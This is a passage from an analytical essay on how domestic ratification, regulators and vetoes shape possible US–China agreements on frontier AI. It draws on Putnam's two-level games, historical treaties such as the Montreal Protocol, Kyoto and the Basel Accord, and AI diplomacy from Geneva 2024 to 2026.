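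A more immediate problem is that most frontier AI belongs to private companies. According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, American courts apply an agreement's terms as law only if the terms are self-executing (written to take effect without further legislation) or if an act of Congress, or something else with the force of federal law, has implemented them. A non-binding commitment does not change anyone's legal powers.

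Suppose the president promises China that no American developer will train a model above a certain size. If no law lets the government stop a developer from training one, and a developer goes ahead, the United States has broken its promise through involuntary defection. The president could ask Congress for the missing law, but that would give legislators a vote on the substance of the deal.

She could also look for existing government powers, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. But controls on who may use a model differ from limits on training one, and a developer might challenge a broader use of them in court.

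A strong domestic AI law would make it much easier for the president to conclude an AI agreement without another vote in Congress. The Obama administration argued that it could join the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement partly because existing statutes already allowed it to carry the agreement out, even though none expressly authorised it to conclude one. It made similar arguments about the Paris climate agreement and a convention on mercury. Critics reply that an agreement needs its own authority from the Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress, and the courts have not settled the matter. If the Obama administration was right, a statute that let an American regulator cap training runs would also let a president promise China a cap with no further vote, so Congress would have made the important decision when it passed the domestic law.

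Congress can also restrict an agreement that it never votes on. It can pass a later law that overrides the agreement, leaving the United States in breach of its obligations, or it can limit the president beforehand. The Institute for China-America Studies' *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* describes lawmakers limiting the president in this way after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. They expected the White House to become more flexible towards China, so they wrote safeguards into statute, mainly through the annual defence bill. Chinese negotiators therefore had reason to watch Congress even though it had no vote on the agreement.

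### Who ratifies in China

In 1986 the German finance minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, said that international cooperation was limited by "the fact that we are democracies", whose governments need majorities at home. A Yugoslav diplomat, by contrast, thought his side would have had little trouble selling the Trieste agreement to the Slovenes who opposed it, because the government could always influence public opinion if it wanted to. If authoritarian governments can generally do this, only the US government has to worry about domestic approval in a US–China negotiation.

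Under Putnam's broad definition, though, ratification "need not be 'democratic' in any normal sense". He gave the example of Northern Ireland, where he presumed that the Irish Republican Army would use its power to influence any settlement between Catholics and Protestants. His model requires only that an analyst can convert different kinds of power into something like votes, but this is hard to do for China. Outsiders can count US senators, but they cannot reliably tell how much a Chinese ministry's objection counts against a provincial leader's, and they may not learn who had a veto until someone has used it.

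The problem is clearest in proposals that assume Western institutions. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would suspend development of the most powerful AI systems for 20 years and put national regulators in charge of enforcement. These regulators would be independent of political decision-makers and could shut down training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

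An agency of that sort would be hard to create in China, where regulators work under the Party and the ministries and face pressure from the central leadership, local governments and favoured companies. Attempts to regulate the power industry independently in the early 2000s ran into these pressures. On AI, the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry tend to enforce rules in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities, so enforcement is uneven. A regulator might apply a treaty strictly at first, but later overlook a training run that a developer had understated, because the developer had become important to national plans and the regulator could not safely refuse.

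Local governments could also undermine an agreement that Beijing signs and means to keep. Much of the daily enforcement would fall to local officials, whose careers depend on growth, investment and prestige. During China's 2013 to 2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials.

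AI could produce the same conflict. Anhui province has backed the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou has attracted cloud computing centres, so local officials in both places have investments to protect. If they helped a company hide its work from national inspectors, China could break an agreement that its leaders wanted to keep. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and the leadership's power to sign an agreement without a vote would not prevent it.

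The civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent. IAEA inspectors work in China alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Neither Chinese body is independent, since both sit within Party-led ministries, but by most accounts the system is a success because the regulators are competent and outsiders can check some of their work. It is only a partial model for AI, because nuclear plants are large, few and difficult to hide, whereas a developer can rent chips in several places. Civil reactors also matter less than frontier models to the rivalry between China and the United States.

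This makes regulatory independence a poor test of whether China can keep an AI agreement. Competent staff, central inspectors who can overrule a province, and foreign access to some of the evidence would matter more. A capable regulator could support an agreement in China without being independent, as long as the leadership still wanted to honour it.

### Rivalry and relative gains

Structural realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power between states, have a broader objection. They argue that no authority stands above governments to protect them, so each must worry about what its rivals could do with any advantage. On this view, a government considers both whether it would gain from an agreement and whether its rival would gain more.

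Suppose an AI agreement is worth 5 points to the United States and 8 to China. Both should sign if they care only about their own gains. But if Washington subtracts 2 points for every point by which China gains more, the 3-point gap reduces the agreement's value to Washington to 5 − 6, or −1, and it refuses. The Senate's views make no difference, because the president never submits an agreement to it. A concession that moved 1.5 points from China to the United States would leave each with 6.5 and remove the objection. But it is hard to see what China could offer in exchange for a technical lead that Washington believed might decide a war.

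Servillas (2018), in *The International Win-Set*, a paper in a student journal, puts the realist case in Putnam's vocabulary. She argues that the international power structure sets limits, like a win-set, and that domestic groups can influence foreign policy only within them. Her cases are the Kennedy administration's response to the Cuban missile crisis and the George W. Bush administration's response to an Israeli military operation. Two American examples cannot establish a general rule. Her argument allows domestic politics more influence than the strictest version of realism, in which the state follows the demands of the international system "at all times and under all circumstances", as a 1984 paper by David Lake, quoted by Putnam, put it.

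The realist argument explains some features of AI diplomacy well. It predicts that Washington will guard its lead even if a voluntary slowdown would be popular at home. It also suggests that China's attitude will change as its chip industry improves. While China depends on foreign chips, it has an incentive to keep an agreement that protects its access to them. That incentive would shrink if Chinese factories could make advanced chips in large numbers, even if regulators in both countries were doing their jobs well.

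The balance of power is much worse at explaining why policy changes when that balance has not. The United States abandoned the Iran deal after an election, without any comparable shift in American or Iranian strength. American policy on AI chips also moved quickly in 2026. Fudan University observed that after the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May, export controls appeared to be shifting from blanket restriction towards selective approval, and that the Commerce Department had reportedly approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. China's power cannot have changed much during the summit, but American chip companies had wanted the sales all along.

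Congress and the administration faced the same rival, China, but reached different conclusions about chip exports. Lawfare described the AI OVERWATCH Act as Congress's latest response to the administration's export policy. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate, but lawmakers dropped it from the final legislation. If the international system determined a single policy, the president and Congress should not have disagreed so sharply about it.

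Putnam objected in 1988 to treating the state as a single actor. He argued that central decision-makers disagree about the national interest on nearly all important issues, so scholars should write "the state, they" instead of "the state, it". He cited Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who worked in the realist tradition but found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the international crises they studied. Snyder and Diesing concluded that understanding the bargaining inside governments significantly improves predictions.

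Some policy changes are consistent with realism. Shortly before the May summit, Axios reported that the White House was considering executive action on testing new AI models and perhaps some form of licensing. AI systems had become better at cyberattacks by then, so a realist could say that the government was responding to a new threat. Fudan University described the chips that American firms hoped to sell as second-tier. That fits Servillas's version of the argument, in which domestic interests can change policy somewhat but not enough to give a rival the best technology.

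In the numerical example, Washington refused the agreement because it subtracted 2 points for each point of China's advantage. Had it subtracted only 1, the agreement would have been worth 2 points and Washington would have signed. Rivalry explains why Washington subtracts anything. But the Defense Department, the Treasury and a chip company would probably each choose a different number, and domestic politics decides whose number the president uses. Realism is therefore more convincing about agreements that could end one side's lead than about incident reports or shared testing methods, where neither side has much to lose.

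### When regulators matter without a vote

Regulators matter least when governments make promises about their own conduct, as in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, and much more when the promises concern private developers, because somebody then has to make the companies comply.

Agencies also matter when they negotiate for themselves. Bradley and colleagues' collection of formal non-binding agreements includes 101 from the Securities and Exchange Commission, 47 from the Federal Trade Commission and 31 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Until the 2022 reforms, agencies did not have to tell the State Department about such agreements. Competition officials were keen to publicise theirs because they thought visible cooperation between regulators encouraged companies to follow the rules.

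An American AI regulator could agree on testing methods with its British counterpart in the same way. Its independence would help, because it would be negotiating the agreement rather than holding a veto over it. But it could promise only what its legal powers covered, and Asia Society notes that China does not yet have a counterpart with clear authority.

Leaders who negotiate personally may still need regulators at the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes the stalling of the Geneva talks to mismatched counterparts and recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts. The mismatch became an obstacle even though nobody at Geneva had to win a vote at home.

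Finally, a regulator can help an agreement survive a change of president. A new president can abandon a non-binding promise on her first day, but only Congress can repeal a statute. If an American cap on training runs rests on a statute, China has some protection even after the agreement ends. The protection is stronger if the regulator is independent, because the new president cannot simply order it to stop enforcing the cap. But the president who negotiates the agreement cannot order an independent regulator to enforce the cap either. She would need the regulator's consent before offering the cap to Beijing, and getting that consent would be a form of ratification.

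## What past treaties show about domestic rules and agreement

Historians can check these arguments against past treaties by finding out who had to approve each treaty, what it required and whether governments complied. Most statistical studies have measured how many people could block an agreement, and few have measured how well a state could carry one out, so the evidence is better on vetoes than on regulatory capacity.

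### Vetoes and the number of agreements

The largest test comes from trade. Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, studied preferential trading arrangements, in which countries give one another better access to their markets than they give outsiders. They paired up 194 countries and checked, for each year from 1950 to 1999, whether each pair formed an arrangement the following year. About 7 in every 1,000 of the resulting 339,910 observations led to an arrangement.

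Their measure of domestic constraint, which the political scientist Witold Henisz devised, runs from 0 to 1. A country scores higher if it has effective branches of government outside the executive's control, and higher still if parties other than the executive's run them. The average score was about 0.18 and the highest was about 0.7. Raising one country's score from the average to the highest cut the predicted chance of an arrangement by more than half, and raising both countries' scores cut it by more than three-quarters. These estimates account for the two countries' trade, wealth, alliances, military disputes and distance from each other.

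Unlike additional veto players, democracy made an arrangement more likely. The same estimates imply that moving one country from the most autocratic score to the most democratic more than doubles the odds of an arrangement, if the number of veto players stays the same.

Henisz's scale covers legislatures and parties but not agencies, so an AI regulator would not affect a country's score. The study therefore cannot show that a regulator with a veto would have an effect of this size. Such a regulator also would not always make agreement less likely. In the theory behind the study, as in the earlier numerical example, a veto player who is easier to satisfy than the executive does not change the chance of agreement.

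Mansfield and colleagues also counted agreements without judging their terms. A country that signs half as many agreements might still get better terms in each one, as the Schelling conjecture predicts.

### Vetoes and the terms of a deal

The same national vetoes that first deadlocked farm talks between the United States and the European Community (now the European Union) later won concessions. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) traces these talks through the Uruguay Round of world trade negotiations (1986 to 1993). In 1987 the Americans proposed abolishing all farm subsidies by 2000. European negotiators could offer only what the most reluctant member states, led by France, would accept, and that was too little for the Americans. Meetings that might have concluded the round failed in December 1990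 and December 1991.

In May 1992, after a year of argument, Europe adopted a farm policy reform that lowered support prices and took land out of production. The reform made a deal possible by enlarging Europe's win-set, which gave its negotiators more freedom. That November, they reached the Blair House agreement with the United States, which would cut the volume of subsidised exports by 21 percent over six years.

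France denounced the Blair House agreement at once. Protecting French farmers was a central issue in its March 1993 elections, and the new government threatened a veto. In September the member states jointly asked for "clarification" of what their negotiators had accepted. The American negotiators had a deadline, because Congress had promised a yes-or-no vote only on a deal they finished by 15 December 1993. They agreed to reopen the agreement and weakened it to the advantage of European farmers, especially French ones.

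The French veto was most useful once the Americans had invested six years in the talks and were running out of time. Before then, it had produced only deadlock. Even in 1993, the Europeans were risking the whole trade round to get better terms on farming.

Clark and colleagues also studied 75 cases between 1975 and 1993 in which the United States formally accused a trading partner of unfair practices. American negotiators did less well against partners with many domestic constraints, and they had more success with Japan, Taiwan and South Korea than with the EU. However, the EU and the United States were about equally exposed to an interruption of their trade, whereas the three Asian economies depended on the American market far more than the United States depended on theirs. The EU may therefore have held out partly because of its stronger trading position, not just its domestic constraints.

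Two studies of the EU's 1997 Amsterdam Treaty disagree about whether domestic constraints helped. The treaty's negotiators had good reason to worry about ratification, because Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty in 1992. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) compares an ambitious draft of 79 proposals with the final text, from which the 15 governments had dropped 39. It uses a survey of party supporters to estimate what the decisive party in each parliament would accept. It also finds that seven of the 15 governments preferred the existing rules to the draft, but all 15 preferred the shorter treaty to no treaty.

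Hug and König count a government as gaining when the final text was closer to its wishes than the draft. They found an average gain of about 11.6 points for each policy area in which both the government and its parliament preferred the existing rules, and about half that where only one of them did. Denmark and Germany started from fairly similar positions, but Denmark gained twice as much. The estimates are based on only 15 governments and assume that every proposal was equally important.

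Thurner and Linhart (2004) analysed the same negotiations in *EU intergovernmental conferences and domestic politics* and contradicted Putnam on both points. A large overlap between the governments' win-sets was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement, and governments with small win-sets did not get better terms. The use of power helped to change the existing rules, as did conflict within governments. That last finding fits Putnam's own account of Bonn, where foreign pressure worked because each government was divided.

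The studies may disagree because they measured different constraints. Thurner and Linhart looked at the views of cabinet members, while Hug and König looked at parliaments, which could reject the finished treaty. Slapin (2007), in *Institutional design in the European Union*, also found that veto power explained the Amsterdam outcomes better than a country's size or wealth did. If this explanation is right, an AI regulator would affect the terms of a deal mainly when it could legally reject the deal, and much less when it could only argue its case to other officials.

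The Amsterdam result also complicates the idea of "better terms". The reluctant governments gained because proposals were dropped, which also made the treaty more modest. A study that measured only whether governments reached agreement would have recorded Amsterdam as a complete success.

### The price of ratification

A president who needs 67 senators to approve a treaty can sometimes win the last few votes with military spending. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major arms control treaties involving the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945. The Senate approved 13. President Carter withdrew one, SALT II, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Approval was harder than that record suggests, because some presidents secured it with heavy military spending on things the treaty did not cover.

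The authors compared two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | Result in the Senate | Main concessions at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | Approved 88–2 | A submarine and a bomber that his administration already wanted |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Withdrawn in 1980 | A rise of about 4 percent in defence spending |
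| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Approved with no votes against | Almost none |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | Approved 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons |

To get SALT II ratified, Carter mainly tried to win over Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom colleagues trusted on military matters. Carter had planned to raise defence spending by 3 percent, but Nunn and two other senators asked for at least 4 to 5 percent. On 12 December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and after that no increase he was likely to offer could have saved the treaty.

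The Obama administration expected New START to pass as easily as SORT because the two treaties were similar. SORT had allowed each side 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads, and New START lowered the limit to 1,550. Obama first promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation and added more after Republicans made gains in the 2010 elections. Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican whom Obama had tried to win over in at least 30 exchanges, withdrew his support anyway. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty on the same terms.

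Presidents seek support from specialists like Nunn and Corker because most senators cannot judge the technical details of an arms treaty and look to a colleague who can. Senators worry that a president who wants weapons cuts for their own sake would sign an unsafe deal. A hawkish specialist's support reassures them, even if they know the president gave something in return, because the specialist would have demanded more to back a dangerous treaty.

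A capable AI regulator might do the same job. Few senators could tell whether a limit on training runs was verifiable, but a regulator with its own engineers could tell them. Senators would be more likely to believe a cautious agency that the president could not overrule, so independence may sometimes help ratification. The closest parallel among the four treaties is the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. Kreps and colleagues judged the chiefs' backing necessary but not always sufficient.

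Four treaties are too few to isolate the effect of the president's party. Relations with Moscow had worsened before both Democratic presidents sought ratification, and the votes don't show whether opponents feared the treaty or wanted the president to fail. The study's clearest lesson is that concessions made to win ratification can reduce what an agreement achieves. If a president won votes for a limit on commercial AI by promising more money for military AI, the agreement could pass but barely slow the overall race.

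### Ozone, carbon and earlier laws

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of domestic regulation coming before a successful treaty. The protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were once common in aerosol sprays, refrigerators and foams. In 1978 the United States banned them in most aerosols. The European Community acted more slowly and did less, so its producers kept markets that American producers had lost.

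DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted further rules for years. It had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The threat of regulation returned when an environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency to make it consider new limits, and the settlement gave the agency a timetable. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that American producers feared losing more business to their European rivals if only the United States adopted new rules.

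One would expect this if regulated companies want their competitors to face the same rules. But a law already in force was not enough, since American producers had lived with the aerosol ban for eight years without supporting a treaty. DuPont came to support one when it expected further rules that it could probably not prevent and had some prospect of selling substitutes.

The Senate supported a strong agreement on CFCs before DuPont did. In June 1987 it voted 80 to 2 to urge the president to seek one, and in March 1988 it approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0. Ten days before the second vote, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. The company promised to stop making CFCs altogether only later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica.

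Senators sent the opposite message about climate change. In July 1997 they voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, whom Carter had sent to Germany in 1978, and Chuck Hagel. It advised the president not to sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones in the same period. Five months later, American negotiators in Kyoto accepted a target of 7 percent below 1990 emissions, while developing countries accepted no targets. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

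Kyoto does not fit the Schelling conjecture well. The US Senate's resolution was public, and a unanimous vote is about as credible as a domestic constraint can be, but developing countries still did not give way. They thought that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first, and many probably preferred a treaty without the United States to one that limited their own growth. A visible constraint brings concessions only from a government that would rather concede than lose the deal.

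The contrast between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols fits the idea that domestic rules create demand for treaties. The United States had regulated CFCs before Montreal, but it had no national limit on carbon dioxide before Kyoto, and an energy tax that Clinton proposed in 1993 had failed in the Senate. American power companies and carmakers therefore had no domestic carbon limit that they wanted foreign rivals to face too, and they could avoid one by defeating the treaty.

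However, the two problems differed in so many other ways that the earlier law may explain little. A handful of companies made CFCs, while almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares the two treaties' costs and benefits for the United States. The American government had estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. Even if the United States had made the same cuts alone, the estimated benefits were over $1.3 trillion. For Kyoto, Sunstein cited an estimate of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Given these estimates, the Senate might have approved the first treaty and refused the second regardless of earlier laws.

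A law on bribery shows the effect of domestic rules more clearly, because the United States acted alone and its companies complained about the disadvantage for years. In 1977 Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, while several other rich countries still let companies deduct such bribes from their taxes. In 1988 Congress softened the law and told the president to seek an international agreement. The main industrial countries signed one in December 1997. The American law helped produce a treaty, but it took 20 years, and in the meantime companies tried to get the law repealed or relaxed as well as to get the same rules for their foreign competitors.

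### When regulators want an international rule

Regulators sometimes seek an international agreement themselves. In the 1988 Basel Accord, bank supervisors from the main industrial economies agreed to require international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors are hurt.

When Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not pay its foreign debts, it exposed how little capital many large American banks had to absorb losses. In 1983, Congress directed regulators to set minimum capital requirements and to encourage foreign governments to strengthen theirs. American banks objected that Japanese competitors held less capital and could therefore lend more cheaply.

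David Singer's *Capital Rules* (2004) explains when a bank regulator will seek an international standard. The regulator has to satisfy legislators who want banks to be safe and also want them to compete abroad. Normally some level of regulation does both. Suppose legislators insist on capital of at least 5 percent, and domestic banks start to lose serious business to foreign rivals above 6 percent. The regulator can choose anything between the two. If a crisis raises the legislators' minimum to 7 percent, no purely domestic rule can meet both demands, so the regulator has reason to seek an international standard. If foreign banks also have to hold 8 percent, domestic banks can hold 8 percent without losing business, and the regulator can meet both demands again.

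American and British regulators announced a joint standard for bank capital in January 1987. Foreign banks had to consider that the two governments might apply it to them, and New York and London were their most important financial centres. Japan and the other countries joined the talks. Japanese banks won permission to count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital, which made the new rule much easier for them to meet.

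The accord was not a treaty, so the Senate did not vote on it. American regulators already had the legal authority to apply it, the staff to inspect banks, and the standing to negotiate in their own name. The accord is the strongest historical case for the view that capable regulators make agreements easier, but it depended just as much on the power to exclude foreign banks from two markets those banks needed.

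Strict domestic rules did not have the same effect in the securities industry. Regulators from several countries tried to agree on minimum capital for investment firms, but the talks collapsed in 1992 when the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to accept a standard lower than its own. On Singer's account, the commission was under less domestic pressure than the bank regulators had been and had less to gain from a compromise. Its independence and strict rules were then an obstacle to agreement, much like the regulatory floor described earlier. For AI, this suggests watching whether domestic developers are losing business to less regulated rivals, since a regulator whose companies are comfortably ahead has little need of a treaty.

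### Compliance and the depth of an agreement

The case for strong regulators assumes that capable states keep their promises. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the classic argument for this view in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they sign, since they shaped the terms and agreed to them freely. When governments fall short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change an economy. Chayes and Chayes therefore favored clarifying the rules, requiring regular reports and offering practical help over punishment, which they thought was rarely useful.

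In 1995, Russia and several other former communist states warned that they could not stop producing CFCs by the Montreal Protocol's deadline. The other members kept them in the treaty and arranged international funding on condition that Russia report on its progress. Russia closed its last CFC plants at the end of 2000. Its breach was an involuntary defection, because it was unable to comply on time, and international help resolved it.

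George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They defined the *depth* of an agreement as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. On the earlier 0-to-100 scale of AI limits, suppose the United States would hold its developers to 40 without a treaty. A treaty at 42 has a depth of 2, and the United States will probably comply with it whether or not it has a good regulator. A treaty at 60 has a depth of 20. Developers and officials would gain much more by cheating on it, so the other side would need a stronger threat of punishment to deter them.

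In an extreme case, the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had the scientists, inspectors and administrative control it needed to comply, but its leadership did not want to.

Depth can also mislead comparisons between countries. If the United States passes a domestic law that sets the limit at 55, the treaty at 60 now has a depth of 5 for Americans, though its text has not changed. A researcher would see a strict law followed by good compliance and might credit the regulator, when much of the improvement came from the treaty requiring less additional change. Nobody can measure depth precisely, because that would require knowing what a government would have done without the treaty. The dispute between the two schools has therefore been hard to settle, especially since they differ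 most over deep agreements, and there are fewer of those to study.

Trade agreements offer some evidence about depth, since economists can rank them by how much policy they commit members to share. The estimates in *Vetoing Co-operation* imply that moving one country from average to maximum domestic constraint cuts the odds of any trading arrangement by 55 to 59 percent, and the odds of a customs union or closer form of integration by 62 to 72 percent. Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse's later paper, *Democracy, Veto Players and the Depth of Regional Integration* (2008), argues that the number of veto players strongly affects which of five types of arrangement a country joins, from simple tariff preferences to full economic union. Domestic vetoes thus seem to be a greater obstacle to agreements that would change policy the most.

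Governments can make a deep agreement easier to accept by including escape clauses that let members suspend parts of it. *The politics of trade agreement design* examined 587 trade agreements and found that deeper ones were also more flexible, though the link was weaker among democracies. The deeper agreements also set conditions on using these clauses. An AI agreement might similarly let a member exceed a training limit in an emergency if it notified the others and accepted an inspection. Someone would have to judge whether the emergency was real, and national regulators would be the obvious choice to supply the evidence.

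### Treaties that create regulators

If countries with capable regulators belong to more agreements, they may have developed those regulators after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires every member to designate or establish a *national authority*, an office that deals with the international inspectorate and with other members. Many countries had no such office before they joined. Members must also make the convention's prohibitions part of their criminal law and declare chemical plants that handle certain substances.

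The duty did not produce working regulators straight away. By 2003 many members had still not passed the laws the convention required, and the membership adopted an action plan to help and press them. Even the United States, with some of the world's most experienced regulators, was late in meeting its obligations because Congress and the executive had not finished their part of the work. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, after President Clinton had agreed to merge the government's separate arms control agency into the State Department, as a leading opponent of the treaty had long wanted. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

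Other treaties have also led to new domestic institutions. Under the standard agreements that accompany the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country without nuclear weapons must run a national system to account for its nuclear material, and international inspectors check its figures. The Montreal Protocol's fund has paid for offices in well over a hundred developing countries to manage the phase-out of CFCs. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but the treaty still gave European regulators a new task, because the EU started its emissions trading system in 2005 largely to meet its Kyoto target.

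These cases weaken the claim that governments must build strong regulators before negotiating. A treaty can supply the deadline, the money and the legal reason to create those regulators. The cases give less support to signing first and building everything afterwards. Chemical inspectors could start work in countries with experienced staff while others caught up. But a frontier AI agreement would have few members that mattered at first, and if one of the two most important could not check its developers, the other would have little reason to wait six years.

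### What carries over to AI

AI is more like CFCs and international banking than carbon dioxide, because only a small number of companies develop frontier systems. A government can inspect a few companies closely, and one company's change of position can alter the domestic debate, as DuPont's did. But CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell their replacements. A company whose whole business is frontier AI has no comparable product to sell instead if governments limit it. It might support a treaty that slowed all developers equally, but it would have more to lose than DuPont did.

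Governments could also check some environmental promises without anyone's permission. In 2018 scientists reported that atmospheric levels of one banned CFC were falling more slowly than expected. Scientists later used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace much of the extra pollution to eastern China, where the authorities had missed illegal production. China tightened enforcement and emissions dropped. A secret AI training run leaves no trace in the air for a neighbouring country to measure, so an AI agreement would depend much more on national regulators and the access they allowed.

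Most of these agreements also took a long time to reach compared with the pace of AI development. Six years passed between Mexico's debt crisis and the Basel Accord. The chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force. The Montreal Protocol is easier to update. By a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without new approval from each legislature. Its original 50 percent cut became a complete phase-out within a few years. An AI agreement would need a similar process, or its limits would be out of date before lawmakers had approved them. But senators would then be voting on rules that foreign governments could help to change later, and they might demand more in return than they did over refrigerants.

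Military value is the most serious difference between these earlier cases and AI. Refrigerants had almost no military value, and bank capital had none. Chemical weapons had some, but Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, years before the convention, so the United States was largely promising to do what it had already decided to do. Frontier models are useful for cyberattacks and intelligence as well as for ordinary business, and neither the United States nor China has decided that it can do without them. The nuclear treaties are a better guide in this respect because they limited weapons that both sides still valued. They won approval when Washington trusted its ability to count what Moscow had deployed and when presidents could satisfy the senators who doubted that ability.

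## What AI diplomacy since 2023 shows

Governments have not yet reached an AI agreement as deep as the nuclear treaties. Since 2023 the United States and China have agreed to hold talks, set up a channel for incident warnings and keep humans in charge of some military decisions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has produced an AI treaty that leaves most of the hard choices to the countries that join it. American rules on frontier AI changed a good deal between the first talks and the latest, which allows a rough check on whether domestic regulation made a difference.

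### Geneva and Lima, 2024

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed that experts from both governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both countries regulated their AI developers to some degree at the time. An American executive order required companies to report very large training runs, and Chinese companies had to register generative AI services and submit them to security assessments.

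The meeting produced no commitments. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the two sides exchanged views on AI safety, and the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that Chinese officials complained of American "restrictions and pressure". The officials also tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfers to China, according to China-US Focus.

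Observers disagree about what went wrong. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society puts more of the blame on the Americans for leaving the talks to diplomats and generalists. The White House's list of participants does not settle the matter. A White House official and a State Department envoy led the American team, which included people from the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, but Geopolitechs noted that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led them. Several of the bodies that regulate AI in China therefore took part, but their presence did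 not help much when the two governments wanted to talk about different things.

Geopolitechs also suggested that American officials had to mention misuse because they needed to address a domestic audience before an election. If so, Level II affected the talks even though nobody at home had a vote on them. But this is a guess about motives, and the officials may simply have been worried about misuse.

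The channel then lapsed. In August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, the Chinese government said a second round would take place "at an appropriate time", according to Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports that the planned second round did not go ahead after Donald Trump returned to the White House. The change of president cannot fully explain the lapse, because the Biden administration did not hold another round in the eight months it had left after Geneva.

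Biden and Xi did reach one understanding in that time. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Reuters reported in Dawn that China's official summary echoed the point. Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

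Sullivan also acknowledged that the understanding changed little. Neither government had been about to give an AI system control of its nuclear weapons, he said in Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), and he called the principle "a good place to start". The understanding therefore had almost no depth in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. It was not legally binding, and Biden made it eleven days after his party lost the presidential election, when he could hardly have got anything difficult through Congress.

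Domestic AI rules were essentially the same at the time of the Geneva and Lima meetings, so they cannot explain why only Lima produced an agreement. The subjects discussed are a better explanation. In Geneva, American and Chinese officials argued about chips and misuse, on which each side wanted concessions from the other, while the agreement in Lima did not require either president to give up anything.

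### American and Chinese rules in 2026

The Trump administration revoked the duty to report large training runs and replaced it with a voluntary framework in a June 2026 executive order. The framework gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

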